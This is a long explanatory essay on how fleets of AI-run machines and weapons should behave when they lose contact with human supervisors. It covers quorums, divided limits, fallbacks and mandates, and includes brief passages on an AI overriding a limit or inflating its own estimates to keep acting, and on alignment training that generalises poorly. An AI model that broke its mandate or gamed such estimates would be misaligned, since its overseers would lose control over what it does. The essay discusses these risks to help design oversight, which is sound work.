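Looking up a past decision also takes more than one controller. If two of three controllers must record an award, a region has to query two of them to be sure of reaching one that recorded it. An isolated region therefore cannot be certain who has the crane now.

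### When two groups both believe they are in charge

Without a quorum, regions might use a simpler rule, where the next controller in line takes over when the leader goes silent. Suppose the near region leads, and the far region loses its links to the other two.

1. The far controller hears nothing, concludes that the near controller has broken down, and declares itself leader.
2. The near controller is working normally and continues to lead.
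3. A water pipe runs from the middle region into the far region. The near controller orders machines at the middle end to fill the pipe for a pressure test.
4. The far controller orders machines at its own end to cut the same pipe open.

Each order makes sense given the information its issuer has, but together they flood the work site. Engineers call this "split brain". A quorum prevents it because the far controller has only its own vote, which is not enough to make it leader.

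The isolated controller may also be one that the others properly elected. If the near region loses contact, the middle and far regions can elect a new leader without the near controller finding out. The near controller therefore needs a majority for each order that requires agreement, not just for its election. Consensus protocols such as Raft work this way, accepting an update only after a majority of copies have agreed to it and pausing updates when a majority is out of reach (Lertpongrujikorn, Kwon and colleagues, *EdgeWeaver*, 2026). EdgeWeaver is a platform for software spread across data centres and local devices that lets developers specify how much consistency each part of a program needs. A fleet built this way could require votes for the crane but not for its logs.

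Giving each new leader a higher number adds protection, because a machine that has seen an order from leader 8 refuses any later order from leader 7. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, use this technique, called fencing, to control what AI agents spend. They point out that a check in the accounting system is not enough if an outdated agent can still reach the equipment directly, so the equipment has to check too. A machine that has not seen an order from leader 8 will still obey leader 7, so each order still needs a vote.

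GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes what can happen when a vote covers the choice of leader but not the leader's later actions. Maintenance work cut the link between the company's US East Coast network hub and its main data centre there for 43 seconds. The software that managed its databases held a vote, in which controllers on the West Coast and in a separate East Coast facility formed a quorum and moved leadership of the databases to the West Coast.

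The vote worked as configured, but the East Coast databases had already accepted a few seconds of changes not yet copied west. Once the link returned, GitHub's applications began sending new changes to the West Coast. Each coast now held data that the other lacked, so engineers could not safely move leadership back. Many East Coast applications also could not work properly with the delay of sending most of their database requests across the country to the new leader. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the link was down. GitHub afterwards planned to stop its software from moving database leadership between regions.

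### Dividing a limit in advance

Voting is a poor way to enforce a limit on routine work, because an isolated region could do none of that work. Suppose the supervisors allow the fleet 30 irreversible repairs a day. If each repair needed a majority vote, the far region would have to stop making them whenever its links failed, even if the fleet had used very little of its allowance.

Letting every region draw on a shared total does not work either, as Zhu and Wang prove with an argument much like the proof of CAP. If one permitted repair is left when the near and far regions lose contact, both could claim it and exceed the total.

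1. If only the near region needs the repair, it must be able to approve it using its own information. Otherwise, the system is not available.
2. The same applies if only the far region needs it.
3. If both need it, the near region has the same information as in the first case and the far region the same as in the second. Both approve, and the fleet carries out two repairs with one permission.

The mistake may not show up in the records. Each region lowers its own copy of the remaining total from 1 to 0, so when the link returns, all the copies are 0, just as they would be after a single repair.

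The regions can avoid this if each has its own share before the link fails. With 10 repairs per region, the total cannot exceed 30 whatever happens to the links. Halfway through a day, the position might be:

| Region | Share | Used | Left | Next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10 | 10 | 0 | Refused |
| Middle | 10 | 5 | 5 | Allowed |
| Far | 10 | 2 | 8 | Allowed |

The near region refuses its eleventh repair, although the fleet has used only 17 of its 30 permitted repairs and the far region has used only two. The drawback of dividing a limit is that one region can run out of permitted repairs while another has some left unused.

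The technique is called escrow, after the practice of setting money aside for a particular purpose. O'Neil proposed it for databases in *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), building on earlier methods by Gawlick and Reuter for records that many users change at once. In one of O'Neil's examples, a company is doing a deal across several continents over unreliable links. An escrow officer first moves the necessary funds into a special account. If a link fails, or a hurricane hits one of the sites, only that sum is tied up, and the company can keep using the rest of its money.

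O'Neil set quantities aside for individual transactions. Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, adapted the idea to give each copy of a database a standing share. In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, which leaves 30 permitted reductions, or 10 for each of three copies. A copy that runs out can ask another for some of its share. At any moment, the number a copy has left is

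own share + received from others − given to others − used

If the near region can reach the far region, it can request 4 of the far region's 8 unused repairs without involving the centre. The near region then has 10 + 4 − 0 − 10 = 4 left, and the far region has 10 + 0 − 4 − 2 = 4. The method is safe even when information is out of date, because only the far region can use up or give away its own share, so its records always include everything that has reduced its balance. They may not yet include a transfer from another region, but that can only make the balance it calculates too low.

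A region likely to have an outage or a busy day could get a larger share than the others. The centre could also allot 6 repairs to each region and keep 12 in reserve. While the links work, this would leave fewer permissions unused in regions that do not need them. But a region cut off by an outage could not draw on the reserve and would have to stop after 6 repairs.

A share is also hard to take back. Suppose the far region loses contact at the point shown in the table, and the supervisors then want to lower the day's cap from 30 to 15. They can immediately stop the near region at 10 repairs and the middle region at 5. The far region may still use its full share of 10, so the lowest total they can guarantee is 25.

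A missing confirmation can also lead to more actions than were authorised. A regional controller might send a machine to cut a cable, hear nothing back, assume the machine has failed, and return the permission to the pool. Another machine could then use that permission before the first one finishes its cut. Zhu and Wang describe the same sequence with payments, where two authorised payments become three. They show that no waiting time is long enough to make returning the permission safe, because an action that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late. In their design, the permission counts as used until reliable evidence shows whether the action took place, and people can permanently retire it if no evidence arrives. Model checking and simulated crashes supported the design, but Zhu and Wang did not test it in a deployed system.

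Only quantities can be divided like this, but the supervisors can assign a single crane to one region in advance. That region can then decide how to use it without consulting anyone, and the other regions must do without it during an outage.

### Merging records after contact returns

When the link comes back, each region has records that the others lack. Logs are the easiest to merge. If every entry has a unique label, such as the region's name and a serial number, the merged log contains each entry once, whatever order the entries arrive in. Databases can apply the same principle to more complex data with conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs). According to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018), each copy can accept changes without first coordinating with the others, so it keeps working when a link fails. Copies that have received the same changes end up in the same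 state.

The method of merging has to suit the data. A common rule keeps the last value written, which loses information when two regions update the same total. If the near and far regions both start from 12 completed repairs and each adds one, both record 13, so the merged total is 13 instead of 14. Balegas and colleagues avoid this by having each copy maintain its own entry, which only increases. To merge two versions, the software takes the larger value for each entry, then adds the entries to get the total.

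Some records still need human attention. In one of GitHub's busiest databases, 954 changes had never reached the West Coast. Users had already repeated some of them, and GitHub expected to have to contact users about others. More than five million notifications to other services had also piled up, and the system discarded about 200,000 of them because they expired before anyone extended the time limit. A reconnecting region could have a similar queue, so it should receive new bans and stop orders before it uploads old records or starts more irreversible work.

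Even a perfect merge reconciles only records. Suppose a hospital has a main power cable in the near region and a backup in the far region. While the regions cannot communicate, the near region switches off the main cable for a repair, relying on the backup, and the far region switches off the backup, relying on the main cable. Each region is within its daily share, and their logs merge without conflict, but the hospital has no power.

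The regions can try to make up for such a mistake by splicing the cables or bringing in a generator. Zhu and Wang regard this compensation as weaker than prevention for physical actions and other irreversible effects, since it can fail, cost money or repair only part of the damage. To prevent the mistake here, one region would have needed authority over both cables before the link failed.

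## What a system should do when contact is lost

A fallback is the behaviour a system adopts once it concludes that it has lost contact. Silence is poor evidence that the centre is out of reach, because a region receives nothing whether the link has failed, messages are delayed, or the link works but the centre's computers have crashed.

The company that runs the link may also have restricted it. According to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), SpaceX restricted Starshield, the military version of Starlink, for Ukrainian users on the night of 14 October 2026, at the White House's request and without warning. Drones began losing contact when they exceeded a speed threshold, which varied from 72 to 161 km/h. Kirill Lyukov, who heads unmanned technologies at a Ukrainian charity, suspected political pressure but did not rule out a software fault. A drone in flight had little chance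 of working out the cause if specialists on the ground could not be sure of it. It might still have regained the link by slowing down, so a sensible fallback begins with simple attempts to restore contact.

### Detecting the loss

A failure detector is a program that watches for lost contact. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes its output as a suspicion that another computer has failed, because the output may be wrong. A timer can confirm a failure only if messages have a known maximum delivery time, which real networks rarely guarantee.

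Most detectors rely on heartbeats, which here are signed messages that the centre sends at regular intervals to show that its supervisors still approve the authority they granted. The region restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives and suspects a loss of contact if the timer runs out. With heartbeats every Δ seconds and a timeout of Θ seconds, detection takes between Θ − Δ and Θ seconds, as *Asynchronous Implementation of Failure Detectors with partial connectivity and unknown participants* notes for a standard design. Detection takes longest when the link fails just after a heartbeat gets through, and is quickest when it fails just before the next one is due.

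A longer timeout causes fewer false alarms but lets machines work longer without supervision. Suppose the centre sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, a healthy link randomly drops 1% of heartbeats, and each of a region's 200 machines takes one step per second.

| Timeout | Missed heartbeats before an alarm | Time to detect a real loss | False alarms | Steps taken before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
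| 15 s | 1 | 5–15 s | About 86 a day | Up to 3,000 |
| 25 s | 2 | 15–25 s | About 6 a week | Up to 5,000 |
| 35 s | 3 | 25–35 s | About 3 a year | Up to 7,000 |

Real links often lose several messages in a row, so the longer timeouts would cause more false alarms than the table shows.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how long it lasts and what the fallback is. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) therefore counts the duration of a mistake among the measures of a detector's quality, along with detection time and the rate of mistakes. A mistake that ends with the next heartbeat wastes a few seconds if the machine only pauses, but could waste an hour if it drives back to its depot. The paper's detector outputs a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no, which allows a graded response. For example, a region could start no new cuts after one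 missed heartbeat but let its machines tighten bolts until the third.

The region also can't tell from the centre's heartbeats alone whether its own messages are getting through. To show this, each heartbeat can include the number of the last report the centre received.

### Five fallbacks

Once a region suspects a loss, its machines have five basic options.

| Fallback | What a machine does | When it goes badly |
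|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Ends all movement and switches off its tools | It is holding up a pipe or blocking a road |
| Holding position | Stays in place under its own control, like a hovering drone | Its battery runs out before contact returns |
| Returning | Travels to a depot or to the last place with a signal | The route is no longer clear |
| Finishing the current task | Completes the repair but begins no other | The centre has just forbidden that repair |
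| Continuing with reduced powers | Takes new jobs from a shorter list | The outage outlasts the assumptions behind the list |

A machine can combine these responses, for instance by finishing a weld, driving to the last place with a signal and waiting there. The right choice also depends on what the machine was doing when contact failed. It can stop immediately if it has not yet opened a pipe, but otherwise it may need to close the pipe first.

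Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, think that too many AI systems halt, wait for people or rigidly follow a preset routine. Their example is a port whose AI loses contact with its remote supervisors while container ships are approaching. If the AI pauses docking, the ships queue and waste fuel. If it keeps to the old schedule, it may ignore worsening weather or a ship that urgently needs a berth. They would prefer an AI that temporarily takes charge, rearranges the docking order and marks the decisions it is unsure about. They propose this as a direction for research and did not build or test such a system. The paper also does not specify how much authority the AI should have. Supervisors would need to settle that before an outage.

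### The argument for failing closed

To fail closed is to refuse to act when the system cannot confirm that it has permission. The case for doing this whenever contact fails is short:

1. Authority that a system cannot confirm is no authority.
2. Stopping is harmless.
3. A system that cannot confirm its authority should therefore stop.

The claim about authority is plausible for any permission that supervisors can withdraw at any moment, since a stored copy of the permission looks the same after they withdraw it. The claim is weaker for a permission they have promised not to withdraw before a set time, because the region can use a clock to check whether that time has passed. Even a system with no authority to continue must do something with the pipe it is holding, so the conclusion depends heavily on the claim that stopping is harmless.

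Several proposals from 2026 would let a policy engine refuse an AI agent's actions. The engine is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each proposed action against the rules before it runs. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call this engine a single point of failure, because if it becomes unavailable, the organisation must either block every agent or let them all proceed unchecked. They consider blocking the only acceptable default where regulation requires governance guarantees, and they want a timeout to count as a refusal. They also call for backup engines and health monitoring, which would make such refusals rarer.

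*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) applies the same idea to obligations attached to a permission. Even if the decision is "allow", the system must complete these obligations before acting, and if it cannot complete a mandatory one, the action counts as failed. If the system had to write a record to a central server, for example, a lost link would block the action even though the rules permit it.

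Refusing an action is simpler for software than for robots. An agent can leave an email unsent, but a robot arm may be carrying something when its permission lapses. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026), which proposes a similar layer of checks for robots, notes that a denied action in software leaves nothing behind in the physical world. Its layer also has to monitor each robot's movements and plan a recovery if something goes wrong partway.

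If the policy engine runs at the centre, a region that loses its link cannot reach it and refuses everything. A copy in the region can keep applying its stored rules. The network company Cloudflare chose something similar after reviewing how its own services fail. Where possible, those services now use the last known good configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". Otherwise, engineers have decided case by case whether a service should fail open, carrying on without the check, or fail closed.

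### When stopping does little harm

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage interrupted a US Navy test off California. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, describes how the outage left about two dozen unmanned boats bobbing in the water and halted operations for almost an hour. It mentions no collisions or damage. For small boats in a test area, stopping seems to have done little more than delay the test.

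The boats are meant to strengthen US options in a conflict with China, where an hour adrift could do far more harm because an opponent could find them or use the gap they left. One fault also stopped all the boats at once, which is harder for a commander to plan around than the loss of a single boat.

The August outage followed other problems with Starlink. In April 2025, the network had trouble carrying the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once, and its connection was intermittent in another series of tests in the weeks before the outage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the network's benefits still outweigh the risk. That may be right, but operators of a fleet that relies on it should expect to use their fallback regularly.

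### When stopping is dangerous

In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied cars that a person drives over a radio link, with no onboard system able to take over. Designers often have such a car brake to a standstill when it loses its connection. The danger then comes from the traffic behind, because a following driver sees no red light or pedestrian to explain the braking and cannot anticipate it.

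The researchers used drone recordings of a straight city road to extract about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another. They simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and braking at 3.41 metres per second squared, a rate they chose as a compromise between normal and emergency braking. They then repeated the test with the front vehicle braking about half as hard. The following driver reacts after a fixed delay. In a simple model, the driver then brakes at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared. In the other model, which researchers normally use for traffic flow, the driver adjusts the braking to the gap and the speeds.

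| Driver's reaction time | Collisions, normal fallback: simple / traffic-flow model | Collisions, gentler fallback: simple / traffic-flow model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 1.0 s | 8% / 9% | 1% / 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% / 47% | 6% / 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% / 73% | 19% / 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% / 86% | 37% / 83% |

If two cars travel at the same speed v and brake equally hard, the car behind needs a gap of at least v × (reaction time), because it travels that far before it starts to slow. At 50 km/h, this is 14 metres for a one-second reaction and 28 metres for two seconds, and many drivers leave less.

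Braking gently gives the driver behind more time, but it roughly doubles the stopping distance, from 28 to 56 metres at 50 km/h. Nobody is steering during those 56 metres, so the car may leave its lane or hit something ahead. Driving on without a driver is worse. Under an earlier proposal, the "free corridor", the remote driver always keeps a clear path in which the car could stop by itself. Brettin and colleagues point out that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle can still step into the corridor, and that a short corridor forces hard braking, which doesn't help the driver behind.

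The percentages are shares of starting scenes, not crash rates, and many of the scenes come from the same pair of vehicles a moment apart. The simulation does not model how often connections fail or how often someone is following closely. It also leaves out steering and any automatic braking in the car behind. Brettin and colleagues set out to show only that such collisions are plausible, and they did. The results are evidence against braking by default in cars that cannot drive themselves, but not against pulling over in cars that can find a safe place to do so.

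Where a vehicle stops matters as much as how hard it brakes. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway, and a traffic lane usually unsafe. In a city, a stationary car is less dangerous because traffic is slower, but it can still block people who need to get through. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects such incidents, including one in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in the lanes of a San Francisco neighbourhood in 2023 and another in which a robotaxi blocked police on their way to a mass shooting.

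The largest case so far was in Wuhan, China, where more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and gave the cause only as a "system malfunction". The incident is therefore not evidence of how often links fail, but it does show what can happen when many vehicles stop wherever they happen to be.

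### What can safely wait

A defender of failing closed can reply that these examples involve moving vehicles, and that in much of what AI systems do, nothing keeps moving when the system stops. An agent that holds back a payment or a file deletion leaves everything as it was. Irreversible physical work can often wait too. An uncut cable can usually stay uncut for another hour, and if cutting it was a good idea, it will probably still be one when the link returns. The actions that most need confirmation are therefore often the ones that can best wait for it.

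This reply is strong for single actions, but it fails when other people depend on a steady flow of them. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reprints Google's account of an outage on 12 June 2025. Google runs a service that checks whether each request to its cloud is authorised and within policy. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed it worldwide. Requests then failed even though the systems meant to handle them were working. Ventrata had trouble with orders and payments, and ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of outage reports for services including Spotify and Discord.

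Google promised to redesign the checking service so that it fails open. That makes sense for a usage limit, because letting some customers exceed their quota for an hour does little harm. It would be a poor choice for a check on whether an AI agent may delete a hospital's records. Both cases involve only software, so knowing whether an action is physical is not enough to decide how the system should fail.

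### Comparing the two harms

Kaptein and colleagues' model maximises useful work while keeping expected violations below a limit that the organisation chooses. If avoiding violations were the only aim, a policy engine could achieve it by blocking every task, but no work would get done.

A system that has lost contact should continue as long as the expected harm of continuing is lower than the expected harm of stopping. The expected harm of continuing rises the longer the system is out of contact, because the centre is more likely to have changed a relevant rule.

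Suppose relevant bans arrive at random at an average rate r. The probability of at least one during a silence of length t is 1 − e^(−rt). Let H be the harm of carrying out a forbidden repair and S the harm of postponing it. The machine should continue while

(1 − e^(−rt)) × H < S

Solving for t gives the longest silence it should accept:

t = −ln(1 − S/H) / r

If postponing is at least as harmful as a forbidden repair, there is no limit.

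The following numbers are hypothetical. Relevant bans arrive once a day on average. Tightening a valve is reversible. Doing it despite a ban costs $200 to fix, and postponing it costs $20 in leaked water. Cutting a cable is irreversible. A forbidden cut costs $50,000, and postponing a permitted one costs $100.

| Time since the last heartbeat | Chance of a ban | Valve: expected harm of continuing | Cable: expected harm of continuing |
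|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.07% | $0.14: continue | $35: continue |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | $1.38: continue | $346: stop |
| 55 minutes | 3.7% | $7.49: continue | $1,874: stop |
| 4 hours | 15% | $30.70: stop | $7,676: stop |

By the formula, the machine may keep tightening valves for about two and a half hours but must stop cutting cables after about three minutes. The calculation uses only the ratio of the two harms, so it won't always match the intuition that irreversible work should stop first. If the damaged cable might start a fire, and postponing the cut therefore costs $5,000, the ratio is the same as for the valve and the machine may keep cutting for about two and a half hours too.

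If whatever broke the link also makes bans ten times as likely, the limits fall to about 15 minutes for valves and 17 seconds for cables. With a heartbeat every 10 seconds, a single missed heartbeat would then be enough to pause cutting. The region can compare the age of the last heartbeat with the limit for each type of repair, so it does not have to decide whether it has lost contact.

The harm from stopping can also change over time. A slow leak may do $20 of damage in the first hour and flood a basement by the sixth, so a machine that was right to stop may later be right to start again. The harm also depends on how many machines act the same way. Two hundred machines that stop together may block every road into a site, and if they instead continue under the same outdated rule, they will all repeat the same mistake.

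*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a more graded response. The system calculates a level of confidence from several kinds of evidence, including how fresh its information is and how certain it is about policy. Depending on the result, the agent proceeds, proceeds with a warning, retries, switches to a fallback, asks a person or ends the task. The paper leaves the hard part, how to combine the evidence, to a later specification.

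One objection to any such rule is that nobody knows the numbers, and a capable AI could reason its way to favourable ones. Failing closed is much easier to check. People can reduce the danger by choosing the numbers before the outage, so that the machine only compares a clock with a fixed limit. Kaptein and colleagues want policy checks to give the same output for the same input, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. A table of time limits meets that standard, but a model's own estimate of harm, made during an outage, may not.

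### Returning control to people

When the link comes back, supervisors can give orders before they know what has changed. Suppose a supervisor last saw a closed valve and an intact pipe, but during the outage a machine removed a section of the pipe to replace it. If the supervisor now orders another machine to open the valve, the site floods, although the order would have been correct before the outage.

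Jacobsen and colleagues recommend a gradual handover instead of a sudden switch. The AI should prepare people to take over, point out which of its decisions rested on incomplete information, and provide a log that they can question and correct. For the repair fleet, a handover on these lines could work as follows:

1. The region obeys stop orders and new bans at once, using a safe stopping routine for any machine in the middle of a job.
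2. Machines start no new irreversible work.
3. The region sends a short summary of unfinished jobs, irreversible repairs it has made and decisions it was unsure about.
4. A supervisor reads the summary for one job, confirms it and takes control of that job. The region keeps the others until someone has done the same for them.

Each order could also include the number of the state report the supervisor based it on. A machine whose state has changed since that report would request confirmation before acting. In the example, the valve would stay closed until the supervisor had seen that the pipe was open.

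If control changed hands every time a few messages got through on an unsteady link, nobody could be sure who was in charge. To avoid this, the region can wait until the link has been stable for, say, a minute before it begins the handover. It can still obey stop orders in the meantime.

Restarting has its own risks. *Automated vehicles* describes a car that has stopped because of rain. When the rain ends, an operator still has to judge whether the car can safely rejoin fast traffic from a standstill. People nearby may also assume that a stationary machine will stay put. *When Stopping Fails* describes a stopped car that briefly moved forward after a police officer had walked away from it.

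Recovery can itself overload a system, as it did in Google's outage. Engineers switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but in one large region so many copies of the checking service restarted at once that they overwhelmed a database they all needed. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The usual remedy is for each program to wait a random time before retrying, and to wait longer after each failure. Two hundred machines that regain contact at the same moment should stagger their reports in the same way, with urgent ones first, because too many reports at once can also overwhelm the supervisors who read them.

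## Orders given in advance and human judgement

A fallback can be enough for a machine's first minutes without contact. For an outage of several hours, a region also needs goals and limits on its actions, which people have to set before the link fails.

### Mission command

Long before radio, armies had to operate when units could not reach their commanders. Their solution, now called mission command, is for a commander to give subordinates an aim, the reason for it and some limits, and to let them choose the method. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* calls the aim and the reason together the commander's intent. Subordinates should be able to act on this intent without further orders, even when the operation does not go to plan.

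Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon and then loses contact. At ten o'clock the bridge collapses. The lieutenant can still do something useful only if they know the purpose of the order, which was to let a supply column cross the river by noon. They could then look for a ford and send someone to redirect the column. The Army calls this disciplined initiative. The lieutenant may depart from the order because it no longer serves its purpose, but must still respect limits such as a ban on entering the village on the far bank.

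Mission command depends on people who know one another. The manual's principles include competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which units build by training together. A lieutenant also knows many things that orders don't mention, such as not to use a passing ambulance as a roadblock. Operators have to test whether an AI system has this kind of sense, and write down more of what they would leave unsaid with a lieutenant.

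### The parts of a machine's mandate

A mandate is authority that people grant in advance, with limits on actions, place and time. For the repair machines in the far region, it might look like this:

| Part | Example | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep water flowing to the hospital first, then to homes | The AI model |
| Permitted actions | Patch pipes, open and close valves, make up to 10 irreversible repairs a day | A list and a counter |
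| Area | Inside the region, but not on railway land | Position sensors |
| Duration | After the last heartbeat, two and a half hours for valves and three minutes for cable cuts | A clock |
| Conditions for stopping | A person within three metres, or three valves that do not match their labels | Sensors and simple tests |
| Reserved for people | Cutting any cable that supplies the hospital | A list of cables |

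Only the aim of an order needs interpretation. A small program outside the AI model can enforce the other parts by comparing a number with a limit or an item with a list, and supervisors can check that program before any outage. An instruction such as "do not endanger anyone" is more important than most of these limits, but no small program can enforce it.

The condition about labels helps when the centre bans the mislabelled valves during an outage. The machines in the far region cannot receive the ban, but they can detect the fault because a valve with the wrong label shuts off the wrong pipe. Supervisors should therefore list the assumptions behind a mandate and attach a test to each where they can. Some assumptions have no local test. If the centre had banned the valves because their manufacturer reported weak metal, the machines would not detect the problem until a valve broke.

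When the aim conflicts with a limit, the machines must obey the limit. Suppose they can restore the hospital's water only by cutting a cable on the reserved list. They must leave the hospital without water, even if the supervisors would have approved the cut. Supervisors can reduce such losses with conditional permissions, which let them make the decision in advance. For example, they might allow the cut if the hospital's tank holds less than two hours' supply and its backup cable is live.

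Supervisors cannot give orders in advance for every situation. Ten independent yes-or-no facts about a site can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a real site has far more than ten. A mandate therefore needs a default for situations it does not cover. "Whatever is not permitted is forbidden" works well where stopping is safe. When stopping is unsafe, supervisors have to rely on the model's understanding of the aim.

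### How NASA directs rovers on Mars

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there in real time. NASA's teams send a plan for one or more Martian days, and the rover carries it out alone. The plan leaves some choices to the rover. Engineers can give the Perseverance rover a destination and mark areas to avoid, and it then photographs the ground ahead and picks a path between the rocks. On the Curiosity rover, software named AEGIS has chosen some of the targets for a rock-analysing laser since 2016. Scientists describe the kind of rock they want, AEGIS looks for the best match in a photograph, and the laser fires before anyone on Earth has seen the picture.

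These plans have the same parts as a mandate. If the rover tilts too far or its wheels slip too much, it ends the drive early and waits for instructions. Scientists on Earth decide which rocks Perseverance should drill for samples, and each sample uses up one of a limited number of tubes.

About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands for around two weeks because hot gas from the Sun could corrupt them. The rovers stop driving but continue simple work such as weather measurements. NASA lets its rovers do less when it expects a longer silence, and the same policy would suit a repair fleet before a planned outage.

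This method is easier to use on Mars because a parked rover endangers nobody, the ground around it changes little from day to day, and no opponent jams its radio. The rovers are good evidence that people can write useful mandates for machines they cannot reach, but only where a machine that meets something unexpected can stop and wait.

### Whether an AI will apply a mandate as intended

An AI can misapply a mandate in two opposite ways. It can follow the wording and miss the purpose, for example by closing a leaking valve that carries the hospital's only remaining supply. It can also use the purpose to justify breaking a limit, reasoning that the hospital needs water and the supervisors would surely agree to one cut. Human subordinates make both mistakes too, but 200 machines that run the same model may all make the same one on the same day.

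Some evidence suggests that giving reasons helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One test measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training the model to advise people on dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on this test to about zero, although giving advice is a different task from acting. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved a model's test score but not its results on separate audits.

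This is a reason to give an AI the purpose of an order along with the order, as mission command does for people. The support is indirect because the experiments changed a model's training, whereas a mandate is an instruction to a finished model. A fictional dilemma also differs greatly from a real emergency on a flooded street.

The audit result matters for anyone who plans to rehearse outages. Suppose operators simulate 300 outages and the AI stays within its mandate every time. If it broke the mandate in a share p of such outages, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% for any p above 1%. The operators can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is under 1% in outages like the simulated ones. They learn much less about other outages, especially if the developers trained the AI on scenarios similar to those in the simulation. A better rehearsal would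 include scenarios written by people who had no part in the training and had not seen its examples.

A later assessment from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in the team's December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May findings, which show that some training carries over to some distant situations, but fleet operators can't know in advance whether the next outage will be one of them.

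For the repair fleet, it makes sense to let the model choose freely among actions that people can undo, and to have the separate program enforce limits on irreversible ones. This division does not work for weapons, because every strike is irreversible and a simple program cannot determine whether the thing ahead is a lawful target, which is the question that needs the most judgement.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

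The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They do not cover unarmed systems, such as repair fleets and scout drones, or autonomous cyber operations. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

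It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. The judgement also need not come at the moment of attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the requirement does not mean manual control and that a person may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

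The directive sorts weapons by who selects the targets. The last column of this table follows from the directive's definitions but is not part of them.

| Category | Definition | Effect of a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Its designers intend it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | It can still attack those targets |
| Autonomous | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | It can still choose targets |
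| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon whose design lets operators intervene and end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs | The operators lose their remote override |

A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than all tanks of a certain model.

Every weapon under the directive also needs something close to a mandate. It must complete an attack within a time and an area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A jammed weapon that cannot meet these limits must end the attack, because it cannot get that input. However, this rule does not require a weapon to have a link while it remains within its time and area.

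The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications, but its definition of "failure" includes communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes. The armed services must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The 2012 version was more explicit. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it could select and attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies much of this rule, but the directive does not forbid an approved autonomous weapon from continuing to choose targets after its link fails.

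Under the same definitions, operators of supervised weapons must be able to intervene even when the weapon fails, and jamming is a listed cause of failure. A weapon whose only override is a radio link that an opponent can jam therefore arguably does not count as operator-supervised. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming equipment such as missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

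### How autonomous the weapons in Ukraine are

Jamming in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a link. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security describes drones that could correct their flight path after losing the pilot's signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Operators had still chosen the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones are therefore semi-autonomous under the US definitions, even if they lost the link after the selection.

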